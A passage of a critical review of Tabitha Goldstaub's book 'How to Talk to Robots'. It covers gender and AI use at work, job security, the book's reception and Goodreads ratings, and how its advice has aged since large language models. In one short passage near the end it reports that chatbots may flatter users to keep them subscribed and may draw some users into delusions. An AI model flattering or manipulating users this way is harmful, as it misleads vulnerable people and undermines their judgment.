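Care work also leaves many women with less time to learn. Goldstaub nearly makes this point in the coronavirus chapter, where she mentions women's share of care work.

Goldstaub returned to the subject in her *Independent* article of March 2021. When her partner tested positive for Covid-19 in December 2020, she had to look after their 16-month-old son alone while trying to work full time. She then fell ill for ten days, but by then her partner had recovered and could take over, and she could take time off without any problems. She writes that not every woman has that kind of support, and that the experience showed her how gender, AI and the pandemic "had collided".

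In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that housework and caring leave women less time to learn about AI, which then holds back their careers. A woman in this position may know that she should learn about AI but not have the time.

### Does using AI protect a job?

Goldstaub told Brummell that she knew how vulnerable the women at *Riposte* were "unless they really got on board with AI". She advised the magazine's readers to start talking to Siri or Alexa, find books and podcasts, and join a local group. Asking Alexa to turn on the television may make a reader less nervous about AI, but it will teach her few skills that an employer would pay for.

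Using generative AI at work seems to save time. Workers' own estimates in the surveys by Bick and colleagues imply that it saved 2.3 per cent of all working time in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent in the European countries. But the example of the ten secretaries shows why this might not protect workers' jobs. If all ten learn to work faster, their employer needs fewer of them unless there is more work to do. The secretary who uses AI best may be among the eight who stay, but the other two still lose their jobs, so advice that helps one woman compete with her colleagues may not help women as a group.

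Studies have so far found little effect on workers who use AI. Henseke cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard on 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, where users were more likely to report that their work had been reorganised around new tasks, but there was no sign of an effect on their earnings or hours. Henseke's own analysis of the European data found no clear sign that AI had changed the tasks in people's jobs, but the survey dates from 2024, when only 12 per cent of workers were using AI. None of these studies properly tested Goldstaub's advice, which would require following similar workers in the same occupation, some of whom had learned to use AI and some of whom had not, to see who kept their jobs.

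Women may also get less credit than men for using AI. Seo and Chung describe an experiment in which British evaluators saw identical CVs, supposedly prepared with AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question the woman's competence, and they tended to see the man's use of AI as initiative. The experiment was about job applications, and colleagues who know a woman's work may judge her differently. Still, it means a woman can follow Goldstaub's advice and get less out of it than a man would.

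Bick and colleagues found that workers were much more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it and provided the tools. Once they accounted for both, training made no clear difference. Seo and Chung report that managers encourage men to use AI more than women, so some of the gender gap in AI use at work may come from how managers treat their staff rather than from women's reluctance.

Employers also decide whose jobs to cut. According to Seo and Chung, when AI affects a workplace, part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig workers are more likely to lose their jobs than permanent staff, and women hold more of these insecure jobs. Even if a receptionist on a fixed-term contract becomes very good at using ChatGPT, her employer can still let the contract run out.

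## How was the book received, and how has it aged?

Professional critics don't seem to have examined Goldstaub's arguments when the book came out. Searches turned up endorsements, friendly profiles, a summary on a company's blog and readers' comments, but no full-length newspaper review and no academic review. The searches could have missed a review in print or behind a paywall.

The book came out at a bad time, a week before England's second lockdown closed bookshops. Topshop, where the publisher had thought the book might sell, lost its stores after its parent company collapsed that winter. "Topshop's no longer there and Covid happened", Goldstaub told Metcalf. Few people seem to have reviewed advance copies. Only three members rated the book on NetGalley, a website where publishers offer early copies to reviewers and booksellers.

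### Endorsements and profiles

The most impressive praise that Fourth Estate prints for Goldstaub's book is a line from the *Financial Times*, "a fun and accessible primer to artificial intelligence". The publisher gives no author or date, and searches did not find the original, which could be a full review or one sentence in a gift guide. Goldstaub does not include the line on *Chatting about the book*, the press page of her How To Talk To Robots site, but she seems to have compiled the page within a few months of publication, so the notice may have appeared later.

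Goldstaub lists quotations from *Vogue*, the *Evening Standard*, *The Guardian* and other outlets under the heading "Praise for me before the book". Fourth Estate, her publisher, prints most of them below the praise for the book, where someone skimming could mistake them for reviews of it.

Scarlett Curtis, who edited the essay collection *Feminists Don't Wear Pink*, wrote the longest endorsement. She recommends the book to every woman, "whether you know about tech or barely understand what AI means". Chris Evans, who interviewed Goldstaub on Virgin Radio, said the book had taught him more about AI than any other. One of his listeners compared it to *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about the harms of social media. At the time, many people encountered AI mainly in their social media feeds. Audible's page for the audiobook repeats all this praise under the heading "Critic reviews",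 although the publisher chose it.

Beth Singler wrote in July 2020 that she was "very excited" about the book, but Goldstaub had interviewed her for it. Rachel Schofield's podcast interview with Goldstaub, released the evening before publication, was part of the launch.

Metcalf wrote both the *Brummell* and *Country and Town House* profiles in 2021 and used many of the same quotations in each, so they are not independent recommendations. She calls the book "a bible for all tech novices" in one and a gift for technophobes in the other, and criticises nothing in either. She describes herself as technophobic, so unlike a specialist reviewer, she belongs to the audience Goldstaub had in mind.

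Sayej gives the fullest account of the book, on a technology company's blog. She calls it "part diary, part history book" and lists six lessons from it. Her summary is useful, but she doesn't question the book's claims and repeats its impossible figure for the height of the ENIAC.

### What readers thought

In March 2026, Goldstaub's book had 135 ratings on Goodreads, with a mean of about 3.7 stars. Twenty-seven readers had given it five stars, 58 four, 37 three, 12 two, and one reader a single star.

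If these ratings came from a random sample of the book's readers, their mean would probably be within about 0.15 of the mean for all readers. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because a woman who is nervous of technology is probably less likely than someone who works in the industry to read a book about AI and then rate it online. The score also can't show whether the two-star ratings came from confused beginners or bored programmers.

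The 20 written reviews are more informative because several reviewers mention how much they already knew. Three were the kind of reader Goldstaub was writing for, and they liked the book. One had felt "suspicious and uncomfortable about AI and completely ignorant" and thought the book was a super start. Another had been afraid of exploring technology at all, and a third, who had little interest in science, found it eye-opening.

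Readers most often praise how clearly Goldstaub explains things. One thought the history of women in computing was the strongest part and worth the price of the book. A Finnish reader quotes a survey from the book in which only 8 per cent of 1,000 Americans could name a famous woman in technology, and half of those named Siri or Alexa. That leaves about 40 people who named an actual woman, so Jean Bartik and Dorothy Vaughan were probably new to many readers. Some readers also praise the reading list at the end, and one gave the book a fifth star mostly for that.

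The complaints are that the book is too basic and the interviews are too long. A computer science student found much of it boring, which is hard to reconcile with Curtis's recommendation of it to women who already know about tech. But the student admits the book was meant for other people, and Goldstaub calls it "a pragmatic guide for the uninitiated" in the first chapter, so it would be unfair to criticize her for explaining basics such as what an algorithm is.

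Her stated aim does less to justify the interviews. Readers who enjoyed the rest of the book also found them repetitive, and repeating a point five times is no more useful to a beginner than to an expert. Some readers would have preferred to hear the interviews. The audiobook only partly helps, because one narrator presumably reads both the questions and the answers.

Readers disagreed about the book's feminism. The Finnish reader sometimes wondered whether the book was about AI or women's rights. Another feared "vicious man hating" after the first pages, but came to think that women, and everyone else, should take an interest in AI. A third appreciated the focus on women, and a fourth had hoped for more social analysis and less information about the history and state of AI. This last complaint is fair, even against a beginner's guide, because Goldstaub opens with pay gaps, power and who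 gets to make decisions, which leads readers to expect that analysis.

### What large language models changed

At least five Goodreads reviewers wrote in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and none of those five complained that the book was out of date. But in May 2025 a reader called it "a bit outdated now because of LLMs but still worth reading", and in January 2026 another thought it "potentially already outdated".

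The most clearly dated passage is in chapter 1, where Karen Hao tells Goldstaub that the systems of the day are "nothing near the clever, autonomous agents" of the field's dreams. She was right in 2020, but by 2026 an AI agent given a goal in ordinary English could divide the work into steps, search the web or write and run code, check the result and try again if it failed. Such agents are much closer to Janet, Hao's example of the dream, than to a filter that adds dog ears to a photograph. They now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

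Goldstaub expected the technology to improve. "Who knows how much more advanced" Google Maps will be, she writes, by the time people read the book. But she was imagining a better map, and the larger change was that people began having long conversations with machines. In June 2020 OpenAI had given selected developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but few people outside the industry could try it.

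The title of Goldstaub's book now describes something people do. The publisher of *How to Talk to AI*, by the technology writer Jamie Bartlett, says that hundreds of millions of people talk to AI every day. Bartlett's book, like Goldstaub's, is for people who don't understand how AI works.

In 2020, talking to Siri mostly meant giving a short command, such as to set an alarm or search a map, which the software matched to something it could do. Users usually noticed when it misunderstood. A chatbot based on a large language model composes a new answer each time, and its false answers can be as fluent as its true ones. Beginners today therefore need to know how to describe a problem fully, when to check the answer and what to keep private.

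Goldstaub's hopes for chatbots in mental health now need a warning. In a passage that Sayej quotes, Goldstaub writes that chatbots for young people provide "a non-judgmental and confidential space". Most chatbots of that period used replies that people had written in advance, so their designers could read everything a teenager might be told, which is impossible with a large language model. The description of Bartlett's book mentions people who seek therapy and love from chatbots, and others who fall into "dangerous conspiracies, delusions and psychosis", without indicating how common this is. A chatbot that never judges may still comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, but it can harm a user who needs somebody to disagree with them.

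Such a conversation isn't necessarily confidential either, since the company may store it. This also weakens Goldstaub's point that one person's data has little power until a company combines it with other people's. That was a good way to explain film recommendations, but a record of what someone has told a chatbot about her marriage, debts and health is revealing on its own.

The environmental figure in Sayej's summary is also out of date. She cites an estimate by Emma Strubell, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that training a single AI can emit as much as 284 tons of carbon dioxide. That estimate was for an unusual procedure in which software trained and compared many model designs, and ordinary training at the time emitted far less. Training the largest models now takes much more computing than either, and people use these models so heavily that the electricity needed to answer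 questions also matters.

### Which advice still works?

Some of the book's tips are out of date. Hao suggests turning off Facebook's automatic photo-tagging, but Facebook announced in November 2021 that it was shutting down the face-recognition system the feature used. The reasoning behind the tip is still good. Hao wants people to ask every so often what they like and dislike about how algorithms have changed their lives, and then to change their settings or habits. A woman could ask the same about a chatbot she has started to consult before every decision.

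Hao's warning about apps designed to hold people's attention also applies to chatbots, since a company that sells subscriptions gains when customers keep coming back, and flattery can encourage them to do so. It is less obvious how to resist a chatbot's flattery than a video app's recommendations, which a user can change by watching different videos, but she can ask the chatbot to argue against her or take the question to a friend.

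Goldstaub's advice in the interviews to learn what to ask about data protection has become more useful, given how much people now type into AI systems. Her suggestion to join or start a local group and invite an expert to speak has also become more useful, because an expert can discuss models newer than the book. The reading list may have aged faster than anything else readers praised, because every book on it predates ChatGPT.

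The history chapter has lasted much better, since new models don't change what Vaughan or the ENIAC programmers did. A teacher could still use their stories. Hao's remark that the definition of AI keeps changing has also held up, and it is a reason not to take the rest of her definition as permanent.

### The lecture, the television show and the "movement"

On 2 March 2021, Goldstaub gave an online lecture named after the book. It was the first of that year's Turing Lectures, a series run by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the Bayes Centre, she was to cover her career, the book and parts of the AI Roadmap, the recommendations that the UK AI Council had published earlier that year. Adrian Weller of the institute then interviewed her, and the audience asked questions. Leverhulme CFI, a research centre where Weller also worked, offered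 a recording.

The book, written for individuals, complements the Roadmap, which was written for ministers and recommended that the government commit to AI and data literacy for everyone. Goldstaub told Brummell she wanted AI in school lessons, which a government can arrange but a reader can't alone. The lecture gave the book a respectable platform, but it isn't independent evidence of the book's quality, because Goldstaub chaired the council and advised the institute, and would have been an obvious speaker even without the book.

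Goldstaub has since used the book's title as the name for her media work. On her website's *TV & Media* page, she describes *The AI Team*, a reality television show that would bring AI to life for Generation Z by solving real problems. In June 2026 she still listed it as "In Development", without naming a broadcaster or a date. Some of her other projects have gone further, including a two-day hackathon she produced for the cosmetics company Trinny London and the children's series *Horrible Science*, whose makers she advised.

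The same website presents *How to Talk to Robots* under the heading "The Book that started a movement". Goldstaub cites no campaigns, sales figures or groups founded by readers to support this claim. Women had also been organising in the field for years before 2020. The Women in Machine Learning workshop dates from 2006, and Goldstaub points readers to existing networks such as One HealthTech, which supports women and people of colour in health technology. It would be more accurate to say she publicised a movement and invited beginners to join it.

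In the published responses, readers say they feel less afraid or will recommend the book to friends. None describes joining a group or changing how a company uses AI, though some may have done so without telling anyone. The clearest change in behaviour is Metcalf's. During the 2021 petrol shortage, she was driving with about a mile's worth of fuel left when she remembered her conversation with Goldstaub. She asked Siri for the nearest petrol station and was filling up two minutes later.
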